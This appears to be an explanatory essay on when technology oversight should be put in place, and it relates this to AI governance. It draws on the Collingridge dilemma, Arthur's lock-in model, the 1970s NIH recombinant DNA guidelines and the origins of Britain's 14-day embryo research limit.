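# Building oversight before the technology it governs: what past cases show, and what they mean for AI design

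## Why the timing of oversight matters, and how to test whether it changed a technology

Oversight infrastructure consists of the standards, monitoring tools, reporting channels, licensing rules and institutions through which people can see and limit what a technology does. The architecture of a technology is its basic technical design, such as whether a car runs on steam or petrol. It does not include the technology's settings or uses, such as how fast an owner may drive the car. Oversight and architecture can shape each other. A reporting duty may burden one design more than its rival, and a design that spreads early may leave regulators with few workable rules to choose from.

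People who want oversight to "come first" can mean different things. A control may precede the capability itself, as when lawmakers limit how long laboratories may grow human embryos before any laboratory can reach the limit. It may also arrive when the capability exists but few people use it, as did the 1970s safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. If regulators add a control once the technology is in wide use, it is a retrofit. Engineers may settle a product's design before many people have bought it, so a rule that looks early by sales figures may come too late to change the architecture.

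### The Collingridge dilemma

Discussions of timing usually start with *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), a book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

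The dilemma concerns both information and power. Information is scarce at first because a new technology keeps changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have bought it, built on it and changed their habits around it. The power to change the technology declines later because those people now have an interest in keeping it. Collingridge described several ways this happens, some of which do not require lobbying. In what he called the hedging circle, electricity planners forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right. Large unit size, long lead times, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure all make a mistaken choice slower and more expensive to correct.

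Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people could find quickly and correct cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proved mistaken. In practice, corrigibility favours many small units over a few very large ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several technical options open. This means losing economies of scale. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge did not say how to identify the people a technology would affect, or how to give them real influence over the decision.

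The record since 1980 contradicts the dilemma's literal implication that nobody can ever control a technology well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the tension is real but less disabling than its strongest versions suggest. New technologies often do harm through old mechanisms. Regulators facing a novel factory process already know what soot and sulphur do, so the dilemma's information problem hardly applies. Controls in such cases tend to lag and then catch up. The article gives one estimate that annual US deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, and attributes the fall to tighter controls on a long-established industry. Civil aviation's rare disasters are hard to predict, but the industry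 can still be controlled because a limited number of competent operators use highly standardised equipment and nearly everyone accepts strict control.

The same article also identifies where the dilemma is most severe. One case is a newly discovered mechanism of harm, such as the destruction of stratospheric ozone by chlorofluorocarbons, which scientists described in the 1970s, when the chemicals were already in large-scale use. Another is a broad capability whose dangers depend on how people use it. Perhaps the hardest to regulate are technologies with no clear boundary, among which the article includes artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. A rule aimed at the name of such a technology can miss the activity that matters, as when researchers easily worked around clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. Controls that arrive late but catch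 up count as a success only where the damage accumulates gradually and stops short of sudden or irreversible collapse.

### Path dependence and Arthur's model

Path dependence means that earlier choices change the advantages and disadvantages of later ones. Lock-in occurs when a design or rule persists because switching is too expensive or difficult, even if a better one exists. The best-known formal account of both, a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, shows that a technology can become entrenched without anyone defending it.

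Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. The orthodox view in economics was that markets choose the best technology. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with making that view conditional, since markets may fail to choose the best technology where success leads to more success.

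In the model, many buyers each have to replace an obsolete machine, and they come to the market one at a time in random order to choose between design A and design B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each design also becomes more valuable to every buyer as more people choose it, because experience improves it. Buyers know everything about the present state of both designs and take whichever is better for them at the time. Nobody owns either design, so no firm can cut prices to attract buyers.

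At first, buyers choose between designs A and B according to their own taste, and the lead of one over the other rises and falls at random. If A happens to get far enough ahead, it becomes the better choice even for people who would naturally prefer B. From then on everyone chooses A, and each choice widens the gap. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition of the 1989 article, puts the threshold for A's lead at the strength of the preference for B divided by the gain from each earlier adopter.

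Suppose half the adopters prefer design A by 2 points, the other half prefer design B by 2 points, and each adopter gains 0.1 points for every earlier adopter of the design they choose. A lead of 20 adopters is worth 2 points, which exactly cancels a preference for the other design. At a lead of 21, even adopters who prefer the other design choose the leader. The two designs are equally likely to reach that lead first, and by the standard mathematics of random walks, this takes 441 adoptions on average (21 times 21).

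Now suppose an oversight rule makes B worth 1 point less to its buyers from the first day, perhaps because B's design makes inspection expensive. B's natural supporters now prefer it by only 1 point, so A needs a lead of more than 10 to win them. A's supporters prefer A by 3, so B needs a lead of more than 30 to win them. A's chance of taking the whole market rises from 50 per cent to about 74 per cent, but the rule doesn't decide the outcome, since B still wins about one time in four.

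A late intervention has to be much larger. Once A leads by 500 adopters, its popularity is worth 50 points to the next buyer. Someone who naturally prefers B by 2 points is still 48 points better off with A, so only a penalty of more than 48 points on A would make that person choose B. The required penalty grows by 10 points for every further hundred adopters in A's lead. A 1-point penalty, which at the outset shifted the odds by nearly a quarter, would now change nobody's decision.

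Buyers divide according to taste again only if the charge on A is between 48 and 52 points. A smaller charge has no effect, and a larger one drives away even A's natural supporters, so the market swings to B. For this reason, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the working paper behind the article, described governments that try to keep a balance between two such technologies as standing on a "razor-edge". He advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset.

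Following that advice requires the government to know which design deserves help. The 1-point penalty in the example falls on B whether B is more dangerous or just harder to inspect. Arthur's arithmetic therefore quantifies the power half of Collingridge's dilemma but does not address the information half. An early rule can also influence a choice of architecture that its drafters never considered.

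The model also does not cover every technology. Some become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, grows more expensive with use because the best dam sites are taken first. Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market for similar reasons. Two designs can also coexist if learning stops improving them and the gains from popularity level off. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, lists the conditions that the historian Paul David set for path dependence in the 1980s. The parts of a system must depend on one another technically, users must gain from sharing a technique, and investments must be hard to reverse. Railway gauges meet all three conditions. A new line nearly always copied the gauge of the lines it connected to, even where its engineers favoured a different one, so that trains could run through.

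### How often inferior designs lock in

A model shows what can happen, but economists' real-world examples are disputed. One example in Arthur's working paper was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typing bars of an early typewriter from jamming. Typists learned the layout, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and the layout remained in use after jamming was no longer a problem. The paper also suggested that steam cars might have matched petrol cars with equal development, citing a 1970 NASA study of steam propulsion. That study is weak evidence about what buyers gave up in 1900, because it examined what engineers could build in 1970.

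The economists Stephen Margolis and Stan Liebowitz made the most sustained attack on such claims. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1995) separated three situations that the phrase "path dependence" had run together. In the mildest, early events influence the outcome but the outcome is no worse than the alternatives, as with the side of the road on which a country drives. In the second, people choose sensibly on the information they have, later learn that a different choice would have been better, and find it expensive to change. In the strongest, a market settles on an inferior option that people could have avoided with what they knew at the time. Margolis and Liebowitz found the milder forms common and held that the strong form rests on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions". They illustrated the argument with video recorders, a market in which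 others say the worse format won. In *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) reported that claims of inferior lock-in in private markets lacked empirical support.

Lewin, an economist who reviewed the QWERTY dispute at length and largely sided with the critics, lists the burden of proof among its central issues. Persistence alone does not prove lock-in, because by that standard every successful technology would count as a market failure. Anyone who claims that a bad design won by accident must identify a better one and show that it was available and worth the cost of switching.

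Much of the case for early oversight survives this. The middle situation, a reasonable choice that people later regret and can reverse only at great expense, is the Collingridge dilemma. Margolis and Liebowitz accept that it is common but deny that it shows a market failure, because nobody could have done better with what they knew. A regulator who wants to avoid the expense doesn't need to prove a market failure, only that switching will be expensive and that more information is coming. Their test also concerns whether a technology serves the people who adopt it, whereas oversight often concerns harm to third parties, whose losses don't affect the buyer's choice. The 1998 article also limits its finding to private markets, adding that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Licensing rules, official standards and research guidelines are nonmarket contexts, and no competitor can undercut a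 bad regulation.

### Acting early and waiting

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on governing the most capable AI models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the fuller recent arguments for acting early. It argues that early design choices create path dependence and that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Its main example is the internet, whose designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Those early conventions still affect the cost of security.

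The example is useful because the warnings came early. A 1976 article in a computing journal documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and criticized existing operating systems for making security very hard to achieve. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained. According to Bommasani and colleagues, by the early 2000s the flaws had become locked in and it was too late to secure the foundations.

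This shows that people knew of a problem while the network was small, but not that a more secure network would have spread as the actual one did, or that officials in 1976 would have picked the right protections. Bommasani and colleagues say that they chose moments when regulation could have made a difference, so their cases can show how an opportunity is missed but not how often early action helps.

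Several of the considerations above favour waiting. Controls introduced late have often caught up with the technology, and a rule written before a technology has a stable form may target the wrong thing. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, regards the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the familiar complaint that law lags behind innovation, and as implicitly recommending pre-emptive control. That recommendation does not follow from the dilemma alone, because regulators who do not yet know a technology's harms also do not know which controls would reduce them. Arthur also warned that exploring many unproven technological paths has obvious drawbacks, as does being stuck on an inferior one.

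Controls can become built into a technology and outlast the policy that led to them. For about two decades the United States classed encryption products as munitions and restricted the export of strong ones, so engineers wrote a weak, "export-grade" option into standards. The government lifted most of the restrictions within a few years of a 1996 National Academies report that criticised them. But in 2023 researchers were still finding vulnerabilities linked to export-grade encryption, in a radio standard that public safety organisations use around the world.

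Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They quote the "evidence dilemma" of an international scientific report on AI safety: measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible. They favour measures that produce evidence, such as disclosure by developers, outside evaluation and the reporting of harmful incidents. Other proposals for AI would build the capacity to regulate without regulating yet. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the harm is reversible and whether several designs are still in contention. If both are true, waiting loses little and may teach regulators a good deal. If the harm would be permanent, or the designs are about to narrow to one, most of what regulators learn by waiting will come too late to use.

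### What historical analogies can support

Past technologies are the main source of evidence on such questions, and they are an awkward one. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared four technologies whose governance people have proposed as a pattern for AI. The comparison rests on a few characteristics:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
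|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the field as it stood around 1975. No two columns match, and Vermeer concluded that none of the four technologies is a perfect analogue for AI. Which comes closest depends partly on technical facts about AI. If dangerous systems need scarce, specialised hardware, inspectors can count that hardware, and the nuclear precedent becomes relevant. If people can build such systems on ordinary computers, encryption is the closer precedent, because governments found they could not stop software and knowledge from spreading.

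Careful readers can also draw opposite lessons from the same history, because the historical record doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Bommasani and colleagues see the internet as a missed chance to build in security, while Vermeer suggests that its early development might be a best case of governance led by the private sector, with public money and few official constraints. Vermeer also applies the Collingridge dilemma to the internet, noting that a different design for the system that translates website names into network addresses might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments. But he declines to say whether stronger government control would have left the world better or worse off.

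The choice of cases is another difficulty. Vermeer picked technologies that influential people were already invoking, and Bommasani and colleagues picked critical junctures. Technologies that an early rule ended have few admirers and thin records, so any collection of famous cases probably understates how often this happens. A handful of histories can show that a mechanism has operated and under what conditions, but not how frequently it operates.

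### Three questions for each case

One test is whether the control came before the design was settled, which in Arthur's terms happens once people who would otherwise prefer a rival choose the leading design anyway. The control probably came early enough if rival designs were still attracting money and orders when it took effect, and if engineers could still change the design without scrapping what they had built. The date of a law is weak evidence by itself.

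The test of whether oversight changed a technology is whether the same design would have won without it. Margolis and Liebowitz placed the burden of proof on those who claim lock-in, and it falls equally on those who claim that oversight made a difference. A control and a design that arrive together may be unrelated. The case for influence is stronger if the eventual winner was behind when the control began, if countries without the control chose differently, or if designers at the time gave the control as their reason. It is weak if the winner was already pulling ahead on cost or performance.

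One test of oversight is whether people could change the control when it proved wrong. This applies Collingridge's idea of control cost to the rule instead of the technology. The answer depends largely on how regulators wrote the rule. A design standard prescribes how to build a thing, which ties the rule to one architecture. A performance standard prescribes the result and leaves the design open, but it often relies on a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the regulators care about, and engineers may learn to satisfy only the proxy. The relevant evidence is how long the rule stayed in force after its faults were plain, and how much the change cost those who had built to the old version.

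## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982: safety rules that specified the organism

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different sources in one molecule. Scientists put the molecule into a living cell, which copies it each time the cell divides. They developed the technique in the early 1970s and paused some of the experiments in 1974. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, they agreed on terms for resuming the paused experiments. From 1976 they worked under guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research.

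The architecture in this case consists of a host, the cell that receives the new DNA, and a vector, the piece of DNA that carries it in. The vector is usually a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. The NIH guidelines covered laboratory buildings and equipment, as safety rules for dangerous germs already did, but they also specified the host and vector. Most of their detail concerned K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

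### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

The first objection was to an experiment still being planned. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory rodents, into *E. coli*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Mertz explained the plan at a summer course taught by Robert Pollack. Pollack telephoned Berg, alarmed that *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz and Berg dropped the experiment.

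In 1973, John Morrow, another student of Berg's, cloned frog DNA in *E. coli* with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. If bacteria could copy frog DNA, they could probably copy dangerous animal genes too, and might even manufacture drugs. Yi credits this experiment with prompting both the moratorium and the first commercial interest in the technique.

In July 1974, Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments. These included giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics they did not already resist, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. The signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists had never before voluntarily adopted a moratorium in a new field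 of research.

The meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) puts the attendance at 150, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 representatives of the press and four lawyers. Alexander Capron, who attended, recalled that the legal experts warned the scientists to act before less sympathetic outsiders did (Connecticut Public, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025). The participants recommended resuming most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated hazard of each type of experiment, but holding off on the most dangerous experiments.

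NIH's advisory committee met immediately after the Asilomar conference and adopted its recommendations as temporary rules. The committee spent the rest of 1975 writing detailed rules, at one point comparing three drafts line by line and voting on each item. NIH held a public meeting on the result in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June.

Nobody knew at the time whether the hazard was real. NIH acknowledged that it knew of no dangerous organism created by recombinant DNA. It also expected most such organisms to die out, because foreign genes usually burden a cell and slow its growth. It calculated that a strain that began as 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival would fall to one in a million in little more than 200 generations. People worried more about exceptions such as genes for antibiotic resistance, which would help their hosts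 survive wherever doctors or farmers used the drugs. The committee therefore started with strict precautions, planned to relax them only on evidence, and required a review at least once a year.

### Physical and biological containment

The guidelines used two scales. Physical containment, from P1 to P4, kept organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, made them unlikely to survive if they escaped. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that every permitted experiment needed a level on each scale, so that one barrier would still hold if the other failed.

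P1 required the standard good practice of any microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added increasingly strict procedures and equipment, including safety cabinets and air pressure below that of the surrounding building, so that air leaked inwards. P4 required an isolated facility designed for maximum containment, and few existed.

EK1 was ordinary K-12 with a vector that could not easily spread to other bacteria. K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy human bowel, but it can survive the trip through and might pass a plasmid to the bacteria living there. EK1 vectors therefore had to be plasmids that cannot promote their own transfer, or bacterial viruses that rarely infect wild strains.

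EK2 required scientists to weaken the host, the vector or both by genetic modification, and to prove in laboratory tests that this worked. Outside special laboratory conditions, the survival rate of a genetic marker on the vector could be no more than one in 100 million. The test tracked the marker instead of the bacterium because a dying cell might pass its foreign DNA to a hardier one. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system by January 1977.

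A millilitre of dense bacterial culture holds about a billion cells. If a technician spilled that much, the EK2 limit would allow the foreign DNA to persist in about ten of them. Ten litres hold 10,000 times as many cells, so the limit would allow it to persist in about 100,000. The guidelines accordingly restricted cultures known to make harmful products to less than ten litres, unless the committee granted an exception.

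The required levels rose as the source of the foreign DNA came closer to humans. These are some of the combinations for "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist cloned an unsorted mixture of an organism's DNA in K-12:

| Source of the foreign DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants that carry no known pathogen and make no toxin | P2 and EK1 |
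| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The committee chose this order because proteins from species closely related to humans are more likely to act on the human body, and their tissue is more likely to contain viruses that infect people. Embryonic tissue carries fewer viruses, so primate DNA from embryos needed only P3 and EK2. A scientist who purified a single harmless fragment to 99 per cent could drop one step on either scale. The guidelines also banned some work, such as cloning genes for the most potent toxins and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment.

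Because no EK3 system existed, shotgun experiments with adult primate DNA could proceed only in a P4 facility. Shotgun experiments with DNA from any mammal also could not begin until an EK2 system was certified.

### A strain built to die outside the laboratory

Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, had proposed such a strain at Asilomar and volunteered to make it, as Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported. His strain, chi-1776, was a version of K-12 that needed two substances a laboratory could supply but most natural environments would not. One was diaminopimelic acid, which *E. coli* uses to build its cell wall. A growing cell that runs out of it bursts. The other was thymine or thymidine, which the cell needed to copy its DNA.

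Other mutations made the strain sensitive to bile, ultraviolet light and changes in salt concentration. Bacteria can regain a lost function by further mutation, so where possible Curtiss deleted whole stretches of DNA or disabled the same function twice. The patent *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same* describes this method. The strain did not survive passage through the gut of germ-free rats, which have no resident bacteria to compete with it.

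Certification was slow. The committee approved its first EK2 system in April 1976, 14 months after Asilomar. By January 1977, NIH had certified chi-1776 with either of two plasmids, together with one virus-based system.

NIH warned in its 1976 decision that organisms weak enough to meet the EK2 limit might also grow poorly in the laboratory, and that more experience would show whether some important research was possible with them at all. Scientists who needed EK2 also had only a few hosts and vectors to choose from, compared with many for EK1. Industry used chi-1776 for a time, but laboratories eventually abandoned it for strains that were easier to work with, according to *Safety by design*, a review of biological containment.

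Another strain, DP50, shows the same trade-off. *D-Alanine-Controlled Transient Intestinal Mono-Colonization with Non-Laboratory-Adapted Commensal E. coli Strain HS* describes it as less enfeebled and meant to be more stable in the laboratory. DP50 needed the same two nutrients as chi-1776 but survived better in the gut. When researchers gave germ-free animals more than ten million cells, mutants that no longer needed diaminopimelic acid permanently colonized their guts.

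### The uncertified plasmid in San Francisco

The delays came during a commercial race. Boyer had co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976, and several groups wanted to be first to clone the insulin gene. One was Howard Goodman's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, where Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, was working on the rat gene.

Yi reports that Ullrich obtained a plasmid named pBR322 from Boyer's laboratory and used it from 16 January to 3 March 1977. Ullrich believed it was approved. But under the guidelines, the NIH director had to certify a system after a committee recommended it, and the director had not yet certified pBR322. The San Francisco scientists discovered the breach on 4 February but kept studying the clones, one of which contained insulin sequences. They later destroyed the clones.

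The group's published paper described an experiment with a different plasmid, pMB9, which NIH had certified. Some people doubted this account because the group finished the work only three weeks after the certification. The university investigated the breach after rumours spread, and a reporter soon asked Boyer about an unkillable virus created by accident.

There is no sign that the episode endangered anyone, and NIH later certified pBR322, but it does show how little NIH knew about what laboratories were doing. The guidelines made each principal investigator responsible for compliance, with a local committee to check the facilities, and nobody outside the laboratory noticed the uncertified plasmid while the work was under way. NIH also had authority only over research it funded. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for their own grants, but compliance was voluntary for companies.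 Stanford had suggested that it could enforce safety through the patent it was seeking on the technique, by requiring licensees to obey the NIH rules. Yi finds little evidence in the insulin race that anyone effectively regulated the technology's use.

### How the rules were relaxed

By mid-1977, some of the people who had helped write the rules thought they were too strict. Curtiss (1977) had come to believe that experiments with K-12 were harmless and called for lighter containment, even though that would remove much of the need for his own strain. He wrote while Congress was considering bills to regulate the research more tightly.

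When volunteers swallowed the bacterium K-12, it did not establish itself in their intestines. Specialists in gut infections reviewed this and other work at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. A bacterium needs many separate traits to cause an epidemic, and K-12 had lost several of them during decades in the laboratory. Regulators still rely on these findings. *Safety and efficacy of a feed additive consisting of l‐methionine*, a 2022 European safety opinion, cites publications from that period as evidence that K-12 is harmless and does not colonise the human gut.

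Biologists also discovered in 1977 that stretches of non-coding DNA interrupt most animal genes. Animal cells remove these stretches when they read a gene, but bacteria cannot, so a bacterium that picked up a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working animal protein. This discovery weakened one of the two reasons for treating primate DNA as the most hazardous. NIH tested the other reason, the fear of hidden viruses, by cloning the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, in *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected.

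NIH finished revising its guidelines at the end of 1978, and the new version of January 1979 lowered the containment requirements for K-12. *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, by the NIH director who had issued the original rules, concerns the next step, which was to exempt K-12 experiments from the guidelines. By 1982 most work with K-12 was exempt, and that year US regulators approved human insulin made in *E. coli*, the first drug from recombinant DNA. NIH had also enlarged the advisory committee in 1979 to include a wider range of views, so molecular biologists were not alone in deciding to loosen the rules.

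This evidence was strong for K-12 and much weaker for other organisms. The tests showed that K-12 was a poor coloniser and that particular viral DNA was harmless inside it. They could not show that recombinant DNA was safe in every host, and NIH kept rules for hosts that can cause disease.

### What Asilomar left out

Critics have long argued that the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem too narrowly. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded human genetic engineering and the use of the technique in weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) shows that weapons came up anyway. A working group on plasmids had called military use perhaps the greatest potential hazard and wanted the conference to call for a treaty banning it. The organisers left this out of their draft. Baltimore explained that participants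 disagreed over whether such a statement interfered with freedom of inquiry. The conference settled on a sentence from Berg saying only that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

The usual defence is that the Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, had already dealt with the matter. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that people in 1975 regarded the issue as largely resolved. Soon after Asilomar, a US arms control official told Baltimore that the convention covered new kinds of biological weapon, and the convention's members confirmed in 1980 that this included recombinant DNA. But the Soviet Union had started a secret weapons programme using recombinant DNA before the conference met. A sentence in a scientists' declaration would hardly have stopped that programme,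 though open discussion might have drawn attention to the treaty's lack of inspections.

The complaint about ethics and the public is harder to answer. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the research, but they did not invite him. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent a written statement, but nobody from the group attended. One member, Jonathan King, said a single left-wing guest among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

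The agenda did not cover commercial interests, although they already existed. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, naming as inventors Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter calling for a pause. Berg knew of the application and worried that publicity would disrupt the safety discussions. Few participants heard about it.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) defend the conference by its results in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. The early fears proved greatly overstated, the rules changed as scientists learned more, and the research produced insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. Imperiale told NPR that leaving the matter to experts was appropriate in 1975, when very few people could do the work, but that researchers alone should not decide such questions today. If he is right about why it worked, the precedent is less useful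 for widely accessible technologies, the case in which Vermeer thought AI governance might borrow from genetic engineering.

NIH later heard some of the missing views when it brought in advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment for its public meeting in 1976. These advisers had little effect, since by Yi's account the final guidelines followed the lines that the scientific experts had recommended.

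About 300 people, including many early-career researchers, met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. The guest list was wider than in 1975, and the agenda now included weapons. Instead of a single set of rules, the participants produced 27 statements, each supported by at least a tenth of those attending. One of the statements condemned biological weapons. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that 49 organisations signed a statement disputing the meeting's democratic legitimacy. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves, not the particular rules it produced.

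The narrow agenda had a practical advantage that its critics tend to overlook. Experiments can show whether K-12 survives in the gut, and the results gave NIH grounds for changing the rules, whereas no experiment could have settled who should control genetic engineering. Because the agenda was narrow, though, the guidelines contained no other basis for restricting the work once the safety evidence came in.

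### Whether the rules chose the organism

The controls came before any product or industry existed but, unlike the limit on embryo research, after the capability. Although this was early in the technology's history, it was late for influencing the choice of host. Laboratories had grown K-12 for decades, and NIH wrote in 1976 that scientists had studied it more intensively than any other organism. Yeast and other possible hosts still lacked usable vectors. In the terms of Arthur's model, K-12 already had a long lead from accumulated knowledge.

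NIH could have tried to reverse that lead. Some commentators wanted it to ban *E. coli* at once or set a date for replacing it, because other strains of the species live in people. Fredrickson refused, arguing that any new host would raise the same safety questions and that scientists understood the alternatives less well. The guidelines encouraged work on other bacteria, especially *Bacillus subtilis*, which does not live in humans. But under those guidelines a new host should offer some distinct advantage over K-12, and its developers had to get it certified.

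These provisions probably reinforced K-12's position for a few years, and the later exemption still helps it. UC San Diego's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines* tells researchers that exempt status brings faster review. The claim that the rules made K-12 the standard host is much weaker, because it already was when NIH wrote them. The rules also didn't consistently favour K-12. A laboratory needed a P4 facility to clone unsorted DNA from an adult monkey in K-12, but only a P3 facility to put such DNA into cultured animal cells using a disabled polyoma virus as the vector.

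Drug manufacturing later moved beyond K-12. Hamster cells now produce most therapeutic antibodies, and yeast produces a large share of the world's insulin. Manufacturers adopted mammalian cells mainly because many human proteins need sugar chains that ordinary *E. coli* does not attach. Because manufacturers made these choices after NIH had eased the rules, the choices show that K-12's advantage in manufacturing did not last, but they do not show that the 1976 guidelines had no influence. Comparing countries does not isolate the guidelines' effect either, because Britain wrote similar rules at about the same time.

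Chi-1776 was the design that existed because of the rules, and researchers stopped using it once they had a choice. Some of its features remain common. *Engineered Escherichia coli as a microbial cell factory for intracellular protein delivery*, a 2026 review, describes dependence on a supplied nutrient as one of the most widely used safeguards for engineered *E. coli*, including strains intended to treat cancer.

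The rules were easy to change. They were grant conditions rather than a statute, they required annual review, and NIH relaxed them within three years. The laboratories that had to follow them welcomed the change, so the case does not show whether NIH could have tightened the rules as quickly if the laboratories had opposed it.

The 1976 limit of one in 100 million for EK2 systems that use a virus as the vector remains in *Appendix I* of a later version of the NIH guidelines. Engineers use the figure for designs that did not exist when NIH set it. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* reports a containment system that let fewer than one cell in ten billion escape in laboratory conditions, a hundred times better than NIH required. Because the limit is a performance standard, a new design can meet it without resembling chi-1776.

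## The 14-day limit on embryo research: a rule written decades before anyone could break it

The 14-day limit, unlike the NIH guidelines, banned an experiment that nobody could yet perform. In 1984 a British committee proposed making it a crime to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament enacted the limit in 1990. Laboratories at the time could keep embryos alive for about a week, and did not approach the limit until 2016.

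The architecture in this case is the experimental system that scientists use to study early human development. For decades, they mainly used embryos left over from fertility treatment. They now also grow embryo models, which are clusters of stem cells that imitate parts of an embryo's development. Many legal definitions of an embryo do not clearly cover these models.

### How the Warnock committee chose 14 days

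In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Four years later the British government appointed a committee on IVF, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. A US advisory board had already suggested a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, but the Baker Institute (2022) notes that the limit never became US law.

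*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs the British decision from the committee's files. At a meeting in November 1983, members saw a tally of the letters they had received. Eight supported IVF, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. A briefing paper listed possible limits at five to six days, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, at 11 to 12 days, when implantation ends, and at 14 days. It warned against basing the limit on how long embryos could survive in a dish, because "a breakthrough in technology" could overturn that rationale. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, later explained that with such a limit, the committee would have had no justifiable position if somebody kept an embryo alive for 21 days.

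The committee found a better reason in biology, with help from its member Anne McLaren, a biologist. Most cells of a very early embryo form the placenta and membranes, and the fetus develops from a small disc of cells among them. At about 14 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears at one end of the disc. This is the first visible sign of the body's organisation, and identical twins do not seem to form after it. Croft recalled that before the streak appeared, nobody could tell whether a disc would produce one streak, two or none, and therefore how many individuals would develop. She thought this argument persuaded most of the committee.

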